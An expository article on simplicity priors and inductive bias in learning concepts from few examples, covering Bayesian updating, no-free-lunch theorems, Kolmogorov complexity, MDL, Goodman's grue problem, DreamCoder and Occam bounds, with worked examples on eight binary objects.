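# Simplicity Priors and Inductive Bias in Learning Concepts from Few Examples

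## Why examples alone do not determine a concept

In psychology and computer science, a concept such as "dog", "prime number" or "spam" is a rule that sorts possible cases into members and non-members, or more generally a rule that maps inputs to outputs. Learning a concept from examples means working out the rule from a limited number of cases labelled with the right answer. Many different rules fit any such set of cases, so a learner that goes beyond them has to favour some rules on grounds that the cases do not supply. Whatever makes it favour those rules is its inductive bias.

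The most familiar inductive bias is a preference for simple rules, known as Occam's razor. A learner with a simplicity prior applies this preference mathematically by giving more weight, before seeing any examples, to rules with shorter descriptions in some stated language.

Bias matters most when examples are few. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) imagine a learner who knows only that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and has to name another valid string. A learner who thinks of the number line might answer "3,4 -> 5", while one who expects valid strings to share characters with the original might answer "3,4 -> 3", and both answers fit the example. People also learn a language from an estimated 10 million to 100 million words, while large language models train on trillions, which Griffiths and colleagues take as evidence that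 the models start without human-like biases. Once trained, however, the models can learn a new task from a handful of examples.

Machines have recently become good at ARC-AGI-2, a demanding test of this ability. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the transformation that links them and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the benchmark's annual contest rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. One of the top-ranked systems, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), has AI agents write candidate programs and test them against the examples. These tests can only remove programs that contradict the examples. If several programs survive, the choice among them has to depend on something other than the examples.

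### Priors, likelihoods and posteriors

A hypothesis is a concept that the learner considers as a candidate for the one intended. The weight that the learner gives a hypothesis *h* before seeing any examples is its prior, P(*h*). The likelihood, P(*D* | *h*), is the probability of the examples *D* if *h* is the right concept. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the weight of *h* once the examples are in:

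P(*h* | *D*) = P(*D* | *h*) P(*h*) / Σ P(*D* | *h*′) P(*h*′)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses and makes the posteriors add up to one.

Suppose a teacher picks some objects in advance and labels them without mistakes. The likelihood of the labels is then 1 for every hypothesis that agrees with all of them and 0 for every other. Bayes' rule eliminates the hypotheses that disagree with any label and scales up the rest by the same factor, so any difference in probability between the remaining hypotheses comes from the prior. For this reason, people who build models of learning often use the prior to represent the learner's bias. *Logical word learning* models how children learn kinship terms, using a prior that represents the biases the modellers suspect children bring to the task.

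### Eight objects and 256 concepts

A small case shows how many concepts can fit the same examples. Suppose each object has three yes/no features, so that three binary digits describe it and there are 8 possible objects. A concept specifies which objects are members, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible concepts. A teacher labels 000 and 011 as members and 101 and 110 as non-members.

| Object | Teacher's label | "The first feature is 0" | "The second and third features match" |
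|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | member | member | member |
| 011 | member | member | member |
| 101 | non-member | non-member | non-member |
| 110 | non-member | non-member | non-member |
| 001 | none | member | non-member |
| 010 | none | member | non-member |
| 100 | none | non-member | member |
| 111 | none | non-member | member |

Four objects have no label, so 2⁴ = 16 concepts still fit. These form 8 pairs that differ only in whether they include 001, one of the unlabeled objects. So 8 of the 16 concepts include 001, and the same holds for 010, 100 and 111. A learner that began with equal weight on all 256 concepts now has equal weight on these 16, and its probability that 001 is a member is still one half, as it was before it saw any labels. More labels would not help it predict the objects that remain unlabeled. Even after seven labels, two concepts would remain, and they would disagree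 about the eighth object.

The same counting works at any size. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general proof and applies it to functions that take a number from 0 to 18 and return a number from 0 to 18. Suppose a learner sees that the function returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these three observations. The obvious guess is the one that always returns its input, but the functions that fit divide equally among the 19 possible answers for the input 0.

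A learner can choose among the 16 concepts that fit the teacher's labels by preferring the simplest. Counting the features that a concept needs is a crude measure of simplicity, but it is adequate for eight objects. Of all 256 concepts, 2 need no features (everything is a member, or nothing is), 6 need one, 30 need two and 218 need all three. Of the 16 that fit the labels, only "the first feature is 0" needs one feature, only "the second and third features match" needs two, and the other fourteen need all three. A learner that takes the concept with the fewest features will therefore choose "the first feature is 0", which makes 001 and 010 members and 100 and 111 non-members. The two-feature concept classifies all four of these unlabelled objects the opposite way.

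### What Mitchell and Wolpert proved

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made the general argument in a 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. He defined bias as any basis for choosing one generalization over another apart from agreement with the examples. A learner without bias can express every possible set of objects, and it keeps every set that the examples allow. The smallest such set contains only the positive examples so far, and the largest contains everything except the negative examples. Every unseen object is in the largest set but not the smallest, so the sets never all give the same answer for a new object. A majority vote always ties, because each set that includes the new object has a counterpart that differs only in leaving it out. The learner can therefore only repeat the labels it was given, as a lookup table would.

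Sixteen years later, David Wolpert extended the point from a learner with no bias to learners with any bias. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), he scored each learning algorithm by its errors on cases outside the training examples. All algorithms have the same average error when every possible target concept is given equal weight. This is the first "no-free-lunch" theorem for learning, and it depends on averaging over all concepts equally.

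With the eight objects, for example, any guess about the four unlabelled ones is entirely right under 1 of the 16 fitting concepts. It contains one error under 4 of them, two errors under 6, three under 4, and four under 1. If the concepts are weighted equally, the average is two errors out of four, the same as tossing a coin. A preference for fewer features therefore gets the same average score as a preference for more. Wolpert applied this reasoning to cross-validation, the standard practice of holding back some of the examples and choosing whichever method predicts them best. On the equal-weight average, a scientist who chose the method that predicted them *worst* would do just as well.

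Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, object that weighting all concepts equally amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since the chances for an unseen case then stay at fifty-fifty however many examples come in. A proof that all learners perform equally well under that assumption has little bearing on a world where some people evidently do learn. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the equal weighting as a mathematical tool and denies advocating it as a description of reality. On this account, an algorithm's performance depends on how closely it is "aligned" with the problems it is actually used on. Wolpert adds that merely pointing out that real problems are not uniformly distributed does not support any particular algorithm, because one would have to show that their distribution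 favors that algorithm.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker claim that does not rely on averaging. For any algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. Every such algorithm therefore has a bias, and that bias will sometimes be wrong.

A learner often acquires its bias from earlier experience, but its first bias cannot come from there. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in a large population computes one fixed function, and each day the creatures that give a wrong output for that day's input die. After three days, all the survivors have the first three answers right. But if every possible function was equally common at the start, the survival rate on the fourth day is no better than chance. Selection has improved only the record on past inputs. For survivors to do better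 than chance on new inputs, some functions must be more common than others from the beginning. Whether anything can justify making the simple ones more common is a separate problem.

### Restricting the candidates or ranking them

A bias can exclude some concepts entirely. For example, a learner might consider only the six one-feature concepts and ignore the other 250. After the teacher's four labels, the only candidate left is "the first feature is 0". Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this a restriction bias. A learner could instead keep every candidate and prefer some to others, which Wilson calls a soft inductive bias.

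On the four labels above, a learner that ranks all 256 concepts by the number of features they need makes the same choice as the restricted learner. If the teacher then labels 001 as a non-member, the restricted learner has no candidates left, while the ranking learner switches from "the first feature is 0" to "the second and third features match".

Bayes' rule also gives the ranking learner degrees of confidence. Suppose, arbitrarily, that a one-feature concept starts with 100 times the weight of a three-feature concept, and a two-feature concept with 10 times. After the first four labels, the remaining concepts have weights of 100, 10 and fourteen 1s, a total of 124, so "the first feature is 0" has a posterior of 100/124, or about 81%. If 001 then turns out to be a non-member, the total falls to 17, and "the second and third features match" leads with 10/17, or about 59%. The learner now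 favors a different concept and is less confident in it, which seems right after a surprising label.

Wilson argues that ranking is generally the better design, and tests this on curve fitting. A polynomial with terms up to the fifteenth power can follow very complicated curves. Wilson added a penalty that grows with the power of each term, so that the polynomial uses high powers only where they are needed to fit the data. On small and large data sets, and for simple and complicated curves, the penalized polynomial did at least as well as both a plain quadratic and an unpenalized fifteenth-power polynomial. The argument of the previous section still applies, however. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a soft preference protects a learner from bad generalizations only if the preference happens to suit the problem.

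### Predicting well and recovering what the teacher meant

So far, "doing well" has meant giving right answers about new cases, which is often enough. But a teacher usually has a particular concept in mind, and a learner can predict very well without finding it.

If, after the lesson, the learner meets only the four of the eight kinds of object that the teacher labelled, "the first feature is 0" and "the second and third features match" will both give perfect predictions. If the teacher meant the second rule and the learner took the first, neither of them will notice until they meet an object such as 001, where the two rules disagree.

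György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) describe the two standards formally in *Beyond Statistical Learning*. Statistical learning aims for a low average error on cases from the same distribution as the training examples. Exact learning, which Dana Angluin introduced in 1988, requires the right answer on every possible input. A model can meet the statistical standard without meeting the exact one. György and colleagues cite experiments in which neural networks trained on simple reasoning problems answered new problems from the training distribution perfectly, but did no better than chance on problems from a different distribution. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents the same problem in computer vision, medical imaging and several other fields, where one training procedure could yield many predictors that were equally accurate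 on held-out data but behaved very differently once in use.

*Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) describes the classical form of machine teaching, in which a teacher looks for a small set of labelled examples, called a teaching set, that only the target concept fits. If all 256 concepts on the eight objects are candidates, the only teaching set consists of all eight labelled objects, which leaves the learner nothing to generalize to. The paper also uses a more forgiving measure than exact identification, the share of cases on which the learner's concept agrees with the target. By that measure, the two rival rules agree on half of the eight objects, about as often as two concepts picked at random.

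To find out which concept a learner has inferred, one has to test the learner on objects that the candidate concepts classify differently. Abriola, Tano and colleagues (2021) tested people this way in *A logical framework to study concept-learning biases*. In their first trial there were 64 possible objects with six features each. Participants saw 12 members, which all fitted two rules, "feature 1 or feature 2" and "feature 3 and feature 4", and 12 non-members, which fitted neither. More than a trillion concepts are consistent with those 24 labels. Participants had to reproduce every label correctly before they could go on, so their answers on these examples could not show which rule each of them had learned. The experimenters then showed new objects that fitted just one of the two rules, and the participants' choices revealed which rule they had in mind.

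Suppose two teachers give the same four labels, but one means "the first feature is 0" and the other means "the second and third features match." A learner that prefers simple concepts will understand the first teacher and misunderstand the second. But which rule is simpler depends on the choice of features. *7.6 Limitations*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's artificial intelligence textbook, describes the same eight objects with a different set of three features, one of which records whether the old second and third features differ. In this description, the matching rule needs one feature and "the first feature is 0" needs two. A teacher and a learner who both prefer simple concepts could still misunderstand each other if they use different features. This leaves open when the simplest concept that fits the examples is the one the teacher intended.

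## What counts as simple

Counting features misses some differences between rules. Call the three features of the eight objects a, b and c. The rules "b and c are both 1" and "b matches c" each mention two features. But if the only connectives are "and", "or" and "not", the matching rule takes longer to write, because it becomes "(b and c) or (not b and not c)". A finer measure counts literals, where a literal is one mention of a feature or of its negation. The complexity of a concept is then the number of literals in its shortest formula, which is 2 for "both are 1", 4 for "b matches c", and 10 for "an odd number of the three features are 1". The psychologist Jacob Feldman used this count to predict how hard people would find a concept.

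### Shortest programs

A computer program can express any rule that a machine can follow, so program length gives a more general measure. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at it independently in the 1960s. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, defines the complexity of a string *x* as the length in bits of the shortest program *p* that makes a fixed universal computer *U* output *x*:

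K(*x*) = min { |*p*| : U(*p*) = *x* }

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. This measure also applies to concepts on a finite set of objects, because each concept can be written as a string by putting the objects in a fixed order and writing 1 for each member and 0 for each non-member. For objects with three binary features, a, b and c, ordered from 000 to 111, "the first feature is 0" becomes 11110000 and "b matches c" becomes 10011001.

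Regular strings have short programs. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) gives the example of "01" repeated *n* times, whose description grows only as about log₂ *n*. Going from a thousand repetitions to a million adds nearly two million bits to the string but only about 10 bits to the program. Most strings have no such short program. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than *n* − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than 10 bits.

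This measure becomes a prior if each hypothesis gets a weight of 2 to the power −K. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 20-bit hypothesis starts with 32 times the weight of a 25-bit one. The weights must have a finite sum, which Solomonoff's original version did not guarantee. If every string of bits can be a program, the 2ⁿ programs of length *n* have a weight of 2⁻ⁿ each, so every length contributes 1 and the total is infinite. Requiring that no valid program be the beginning of another fixes this, because the total is then at most 1, a result known as Kraft's inequality. For example, the code words 0, 10, 110 and 111 meet the requirement, and their weights add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.

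A grammar that builds rules step by step gives a prior that is easier to calculate. Suppose a rule is a single literal with probability 1/2, two smaller rules joined by "and" with probability 1/4, and two smaller rules joined by "or" with probability 1/4. The same probabilities apply to each smaller rule. A literal is a, b, c or one of their negations, with probability 1/6 each. The formula "not a" then has probability 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12. For the matching rule, "b and c" has probability 1/4 × 1/12 × 1/12 = 1/576, and so does "not b and not c". Joining them with "or" gives 1/4 × 1/576 × 1/576, or about one in 1.3 million. Measured as the negative base-2 logarithm of their probabilities, the two formulas are 3.6 and 20.3 bits long. A concept's full prior is the sum of the probabilities of all the formulas that express it. The gap between the two concepts is smaller under the full prior, but still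 wide.

### Rules with exceptions

All these measures score the rule alone. Real labels contain mistakes and oddities, and a short rule with a few exceptions may describe them better than a long rule that fits perfectly. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 onwards, puts both costs in the same unit. In its basic two-part form, the learner chooses the hypothesis *H* that minimizes

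L(*H*) + L(*D* | *H*)

where L(*H*) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and L(*D* | *H*) is the number needed to describe the data with its help. For a hypothesis that assigns probabilities to data, L(*D* | *H*) is −log₂ P(*D* | *H*). Minimizing the sum is therefore the same as maximizing the posterior in Bayes' rule, with a prior of 2 to the power −L(*H*).

Suppose a teacher labels 64 cases. A 10-bit rule gets 61 of them right, and a 40-bit rule gets all 64. The short rule needs 10 bits for the rule itself, about 6 to give the number of exceptions, and about 15 to identify which three cases they are, for a total of 31. The long rule needs 40 bits, plus 6 to encode that there are no exceptions, so the short rule's total is 15 bits lower. If the teacher labels 256 cases and the short rule gets 12 wrong, the same proportion, its total rises to 85 bits, while the long rule,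 still with no exceptions, needs only 48. Grünwald notes in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that the model MDL selects can become more complex as data accumulate.

Grünwald considers L(*H*) the problematic half of the formula. Once a hypothesis has assigned probabilities to the data, there is only one reasonable way to count the bits for the data, but the hypothesis itself can be long in one code and short in another.

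### Charging for running time

A short program may take far too long to run. Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, adds the logarithm of the running time *t* to the length of the program:

Kt(*x*) = min { |*p*| + log₂ *t*(*p*, *x*) }

Doubling the running time therefore adds one bit to Levin's measure. For example, a slow program of 100 bits might take 2⁴⁰ steps (about a trillion), while a fast program of 120 bits produces the same output in 2¹⁰ steps (about a thousand). The slow program is simpler by 20 bits under Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores running time. Under Levin's measure, the slow program comes to 140 bits and the fast one to 130.

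Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior starts from the postulate that everything that takes longer than *t* to compute should have a combined prior probability of at most a constant divided by *t*. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber describes this prior as based on the fastest way of describing an object instead of the shortest. But Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that length still counts, and counts twice, because each program contributes about 2 to the power −2|*p*|, divided by *t*. The slow program now comes to 240 bits and the fast one to 250, so the slow one again counts as simpler. Filan and colleagues propose a variant that counts length once, as Kt does, and still satisfies Schmidhuber's postulate.

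### Penalizing flexible models

A preference for simplicity can also arise without anyone measuring the length of a description. Suppose a learner compares whole families of hypotheses, which statisticians call models. The marginal likelihood of a model *M* is the probability it gives the data, averaged over its hypotheses:

P(*D* | *M*) = Σ P(*D* | *h*) P(*h* | *M*)

A model's probabilities for all possible data sets must add up to 1, so a model that can accommodate many data sets has less probability for each. Bayesian Spectacles' *Ockham's Razor with Polyhedral Dice* illustrates this with a six-sided die and a sixty-sided one. Suppose someone rolls one of the two and gets a 5. The probability of that result is 1/6 with the six-sided die and 1/60 with the sixty-sided die, so the roll favours the six-sided die by 10 to 1, even without assuming that dice with fewer sides are more common.

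The same thing happens with the eight objects. Suppose one model contains the six one-feature concepts, another contains all 256 concepts, and each model weights its concepts equally. Only one of the six concepts fits the teacher's four labels, so the small model gives those labels a probability of 1/6. Sixteen of the 256 fit, so the large model gives them a probability of 1/16. The small model's probability is 2.7 times as high. If the teacher labels all eight objects and "the first feature is 0" fits every label, it is 43 times as high.

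MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, introduces the idea with a picture of a tree and asks whether one box or two are behind the trunk. Two boxes could look like a single box that sticks out on both sides, but only if their heights and colours happened to match.

Two formulas with the same number of adjustable quantities can differ in flexibility. Grünwald describes a comparison of two laws of perception, Stevens's and Fechner's, which relate quantities such as light intensity to perceived brightness. Each has two adjustable quantities. Researchers generated many samples of four data points from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to each sample. Stevens's law fitted better in 67% of cases, even though Fechner's had produced the data, because Stevens's curves can take more shapes. Later versions of MDL penalize this flexibility directly.

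*A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) distinguishes this automatic penalty from a prior that favours simple models, and a learner can use both. The penalty does not guarantee good predictions. According to *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022), the marginal likelihood favours the most constrained model that is consistent with the data, but another model may generalize better. The marginal likelihood also depends on how each model spreads its weight over its own hypotheses, so the learner still has to choose a prior within each model.

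### The invariance theorem

Program length depends on the programming language, but a theorem limits how much. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant *c* such that, for every string *x*,

|K_A(*x*) − K_B(*x*)| ≤ *c*

The proof uses an interpreter for B written in A, that is, an A program that runs B programs. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest B program for *x* gives an A program for *x*. So K_A(*x*) is at most K_B(*x*) plus the length of the interpreter, and the same argument works with A and B swapped. The constant depends on the two languages but not on *x*.

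The constant hardly matters for long strings. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) recounts that Kolmogorov expected complexities measured in different reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, and concluded that the complexity of the text of "War and Peace" is practically unique.

The constant matters for concepts taught from a few examples. Eight labels are enough to specify any of the 256 concepts on the eight objects, so a sensible language needs to separate them by only a few bits. With a constant of 300 bits, two languages could rank them in completely different orders. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) points out that the constant can be arbitrarily large. Anyone can add a one-word command for a favourite concept to an ordinary programming language.

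When a language makes the right rule longer to write, it can take many examples to offset the extra length. A rule that predicts every yes/no label saves one bit per label over treating the labels as coin tosses, so 300 extra bits take 300 labels to offset. Grünwald likewise warns that on small samples, which program is shortest may depend on arbitrary details of a language's syntax.

### One concept, two vocabularies

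Two binary features, a and b, are enough to show the problem. One learner might take a and b as basic and define x as "a differs from b". Another might take a and x as basic. The second learner's language can express everything the first learner's can, because b is the same as "a differs from x". When a is 0, b equals x, and when a is 1, b is the opposite of x.

| Concept | Formula with a and b as basic | Formula with a and x as basic |
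|---|---|---|
| b | b (1 literal) | (a and not x) or (not a and x) (4 literals) |
| a differs from b | (a and not b) or (not a and b) (4 literals) | x (1 literal) |

The 4-literal entries have no shorter formula. A formula for "a differs from b" must contain a both with and without negation. If a appeared only without negation, changing it from 0 to 1 could never make the formula false, yet that change makes the concept false when b is 1. If a appeared only negated, the same change could never make the formula true, yet it makes the concept true when b is 0. By the same reasoning, both forms of b must appear, so the formula needs at least four literals.

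Suppose a teacher labels the object with a = 0 and b = 0 a non-member, and the object with a = 0 and b = 1 a member. The only 1-literal concept that fits is b for a learner with the basic terms a and b, and x for a learner with the basic terms a and x. Both learners choose the shortest formula, but they give opposite answers for every object with a = 1. The table is symmetrical, so logic alone does not determine which vocabulary is right.

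The philosopher Nelson Goodman turned this symmetry into a general problem about induction in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Let a mean "not examined before time *t*" and b mean "blue", and consider only things that are green or blue. Then "a matches b" covers the green things examined before *t* and the blue things not examined by then. Goodman called such things "grue", and called the things for which a differs from b "bleen". Every emerald examined before *t* is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" predicts that the rest are green, while "all emeralds are grue" predicts that they are blue. The mention of a time in its definition doesn't show that "grue" is artificial, because someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would also have to mention the time to define "green", as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen".

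W. V. Quine and David Lewis replied, in different ways, that some properties are more natural than others. Green things really resemble one another, and the right language has basic terms for natural properties. This breaks the symmetry, but the learner must still find out which properties are natural. For abstract features like a, b and x, there may be no answer.

Goodman's own solution was to keep using "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many past predictions and have used "grue" in almost none. This describes what people do quite well, but it is weaker as a justification, because a community that had always spoken of "grue" could defend its own word in the same way.

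A related reply is that usefulness has shaped our languages and senses. An eye can detect green without a clock, whereas a grue detector needs one, so "green" is simpler for creatures like us even though the two definitions are symmetrical. But past usefulness alone cannot favour "green", because predictions in either vocabulary would have been equally successful before *t*. Similarly, the creatures in Ebtekar and colleagues' model of evolution survived equally well whatever they were going to do the next day.

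### Learning a vocabulary: DreamCoder

Even without a final answer to Goodman, a learner that faces many related tasks can adapt its vocabulary to them. Suppose "a differs from b" is part of *n* different rules. Writing it out each time takes 4*n* literals. Defining it once as a new term, x, takes 4 literals, and each use of x takes 1 more. The total is then 4 + *n*, which is shorter whenever *n* is at least 2.

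DreamCoder, a program-writing system from 2020, applied this idea on a large scale. Ellis, Wong and colleagues gave it a small library of basic operations and sets of related tasks, most of them specified by a few inputs and outputs. Programs that were shorter when written with the library had higher prior probability. The system then cycled through three phases, which the researchers named after waking and sleeping.

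While "awake", DreamCoder searched for programs that solved the tasks. A neural network estimated from the examples which operations a solution was likely to use, and the search tried the most probable programs first.

In the "abstraction" phase, DreamCoder looked for fragments shared by the solutions and added them to the library. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026), which applies the same method to descriptions of events, writes the quantity to minimize as L(library) + Σ L(program | library), the description length of the library plus the total description length of the solutions written using it. Common fragments are often hidden. For example, a program that doubles every number in a list and one that subtracts 1 from every number may share no useful code as first written. DreamCoder therefore also considered equivalent ways of writing each program, about 10¹⁴ of them in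 this example, which it stored in a graph of about a million nodes. It found that both programs could use "apply a given function to every element", an operation called *map*.

In the "dreaming" phase, DreamCoder trained the neural network on tasks it had solved and on problems it generated by running random programs from its library. It typically had 100 to 200 real tasks, too few to train the network without the generated problems.

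A larger library makes each step of the search harder, because there are more operations to choose from, but solutions need fewer steps. DreamCoder learned to filter a list, used that to find the largest element, used that in turn to find the *n*th largest, and then sorted lists with a program of five function calls. The same program takes 32 calls in the original vocabulary, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would have needed more than 10⁷² years to find it. With the learned library, the search took less than 10 minutes.

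On 108 text-editing problems from a programming competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with 10 minutes per problem. It also learned 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical data. It first built up operations on vectors and then a general inverse-square pattern, which let it express both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law briefly. Both the library and the network mattered. On drawing and tower-building tasks, the full system solved nearly all the held-out problems, while none of the alternatives, including versions without one of the two sleep phases, solved more than 60%. DreamCoder still started with a bias, because its designers chose the original operations and the training tasks, which determined which fragments would recur.

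Later work has changed several parts of this design. Stitch, a 2023 system, made the search for common fragments more efficient. *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) drops the requirement to solve the tasks first. It proves that, for certain kinds of language, an algorithm can decide whether there is a vocabulary in which every task has a solution. Language models trained on code can now propose programs in general-purpose languages, as the agents at the top of the ARC contest do.

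DreamCoder chooses terms that shorten its past solutions, but a learner will use its vocabulary on future tasks. Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, tested whether people choose terms with future tasks in mind. Sixty participants built patterns on a 10 × 10 grid from a few shapes and operations, and could save any intermediate result as a "helper" for later patterns. In one experiment, each pattern extended an earlier one, and a DreamCoder-style algorithm chose helpers about as useful as people's. In the other, each group of four patterns shared a part that never appeared alone. There, people's helpers shortened the whole series of solutions more than those of the algorithm or of GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting. The comparison pooled the helpers that participants created most often, so it shows what a group tends to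 save and may overstate how well a typical individual does. Hernandez Cano and colleagues also did not build a model that predicts future tasks, so how people anticipate which helpers will be useful is still an open question.

### What a learner can compute

DreamCoder finds the shortest solution among the programs its search reaches. No method can guarantee the shortest program in every case, because no program can compute K(*x*) for every *x*. If one could, someone could use it to write a program that goes through all strings in order, computes the complexity of each, and outputs the first one with a complexity above 2,000 bits. If the code for this takes 1,000 bits and the number 2,000 takes about 23 more, the program is about 1,023 bits long. It would then output a string that no program of 2,000 bits or fewer can produce, which is a contradiction. Bédard presents this proof as a formal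 version of Berry's paradox about "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less", a phrase that has fewer than twenty syllables.

An algorithm can approximate K(*x*) from above by running all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and recording the length of the shortest one that has produced *x* so far. This estimate never rises and eventually reaches K(*x*), but there is no general way to tell when it has, because a shorter program that is still running may yet produce *x*.

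Levin's search method makes this kind of trial more orderly by giving each program a share of the time in proportion to its prior probability. If solutions are easy to check, it finds one within a constant factor of the time the best program needs, but for a 40-bit program that factor is about 2⁴⁰, or a trillion. The speed priors are computable but also impractical. Filan and colleagues show that Schmidhuber's takes exponential time to compute, that their own variant takes doubly exponential time, and that neither can be computed in polynomial time.

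Practical methods limit the language instead. A statistician using MDL might consider only polynomials, whose code lengths are easy to calculate, and accept that the method will miss any regularity polynomials cannot capture. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) limit the running time in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They look for the program that minimizes the two-part code length among those that finish within a given time. They call the length of that program the "epiplexity" of the data, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract.

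Limiting computation time can change whether a string counts as simple. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that expands a short random seed into a long string. If it turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the output has low Kolmogorov complexity, since the generator and the seed fully describe it. But if the generator is secure, no fast program without the seed can predict the output better than chance, so a learner with limited time has to treat all million bits as random.

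Searching all fast programs is still intractable, so Finzi and colleagues consider only neural networks. Their simplest estimate of epiplexity is the area between a network's prediction error curve during training and the final level of that error. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) replaces such estimates with a formula that can be computed quickly enough to optimize during training. In these methods, the network's architecture and training procedure serve as the description language, since they determine which patterns are easy to represent.

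## Why a preference for short hypotheses can be justified

One reason to prefer short hypotheses is that any fixed description language has few of them. If no description is the beginning of another, at most 1,024 hypotheses can have descriptions of 10 bits or less. A wrong hypothesis can fit a long run of random examples only by chance, and when there are few hypotheses to consider, it is unlikely that any of the wrong ones will.

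Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987) made this argument precise in *Occam's razor*. They proved that any fast method of finding a nearly shortest hypothesis that fits the examples is also a fast method of learning to predict new cases. They defined success by Leslie Valiant's "probably approximately correct" (PAC) standard, which requires low error with high probability.

### The Occam bound

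Suppose the learner receives examples drawn independently at random from the same probability distribution, which the learner does not need to know, and labeled according to the true concept. The error of a hypothesis is the probability that it misclassifies a new example from that distribution.

A hypothesis with an error rate above *e* gets a random example right with probability below 1 − *e*. It gets *m* random examples all right with probability below (1 − *e*)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−*em*). If *e* = 0.1 and *m* = 100, this probability is less than one in 20,000.

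The learner also decides how much risk of being fooled it will accept in total, say *d* = 0.05, and divides this risk among the hypotheses before seeing any examples. A hypothesis of *L* bits gets a failure budget of *d* × 2⁻ᴸ. By Kraft's inequality the factors 2⁻ᴸ add up to at most 1, so the budgets add up to at most *d*. A hypothesis keeps within its budget if exp(−*em*) is at most *d* × 2⁻ᴸ, and taking logarithms gives the number of examples this requires:

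*m* ≥ (*L* ln 2 + ln(1/*d*)) / *e*

A hypothesis of *L* bits that fits this many examples has an error of at most *e*, with probability at least 1 − *d*. The probability that at least one hypothesis violates its guarantee is no more than the sum of the failure probabilities allotted to each, so the guarantee still holds if the learner chooses a hypothesis after seeing the examples.

For *L* = 10, *e* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.05, the formula gives (6.93 + 3.00)/0.1, or about 100 examples. Each additional bit adds about seven examples, so a 20-bit hypothesis requires about 169.

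These numbers are small compared with the number of possible cases. *Occam's Razor*, a textbook chapter by Kearns and Vazirani (1994), applies the argument to conjunctions, rules such as "feature 1 and not feature 7". With 20 yes/no features, there are over a million possible objects. A conjunction can include each feature, include its negation or leave it out, so there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, conjunctions. If they all get equal budgets, 250 examples are enough for the same error and confidence as before. If the learner considers only the 801 conjunctions of at most two features, 97 examples are enough.

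The hypothesis does not have to be the shortest one, which is often computationally hard to find. Kearns and Vazirani describe a quick method for conjunctions whose answer may be longer than the shortest one by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of examples, and the theorem still applies. Hypotheses can even get longer as examples are added, as long as they grow more slowly than the number of examples. A lookup table does not meet this condition, because it takes *n* + 1 bits to store each example with *n* features. The bound on its error is therefore above 100%, however many examples it holds.

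A rule that makes mistakes on some of the examples needs more examples to get a similar guarantee. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, gives a bound for this case, in which the true error exceeds the observed error rate by at most the square root of (*L* ln 2 + ln(1/*d*))/(2*m*). A 10-bit rule needs about 500 examples to bring this margin down to 0.1, compared with about 100 if it makes no mistakes.

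The bound is too weak to be useful with three or four examples. If a 10-bit hypothesis fits four random examples, the exact calculation guarantees only that its error is below 92%. Even for a 1-bit hypothesis, the guarantee is only 60%, which is worse than tossing a coin. So something else must help people when they learn a concept from a few examples. A teacher may choose examples that rule out competing simple hypotheses sooner than random examples would. The learner may also know how the teacher chose the examples and treat the choice itself as evidence.

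Low error also does not mean that the learner has found the teacher's concept, because another rule may differ from it only on cases that the source never produces.

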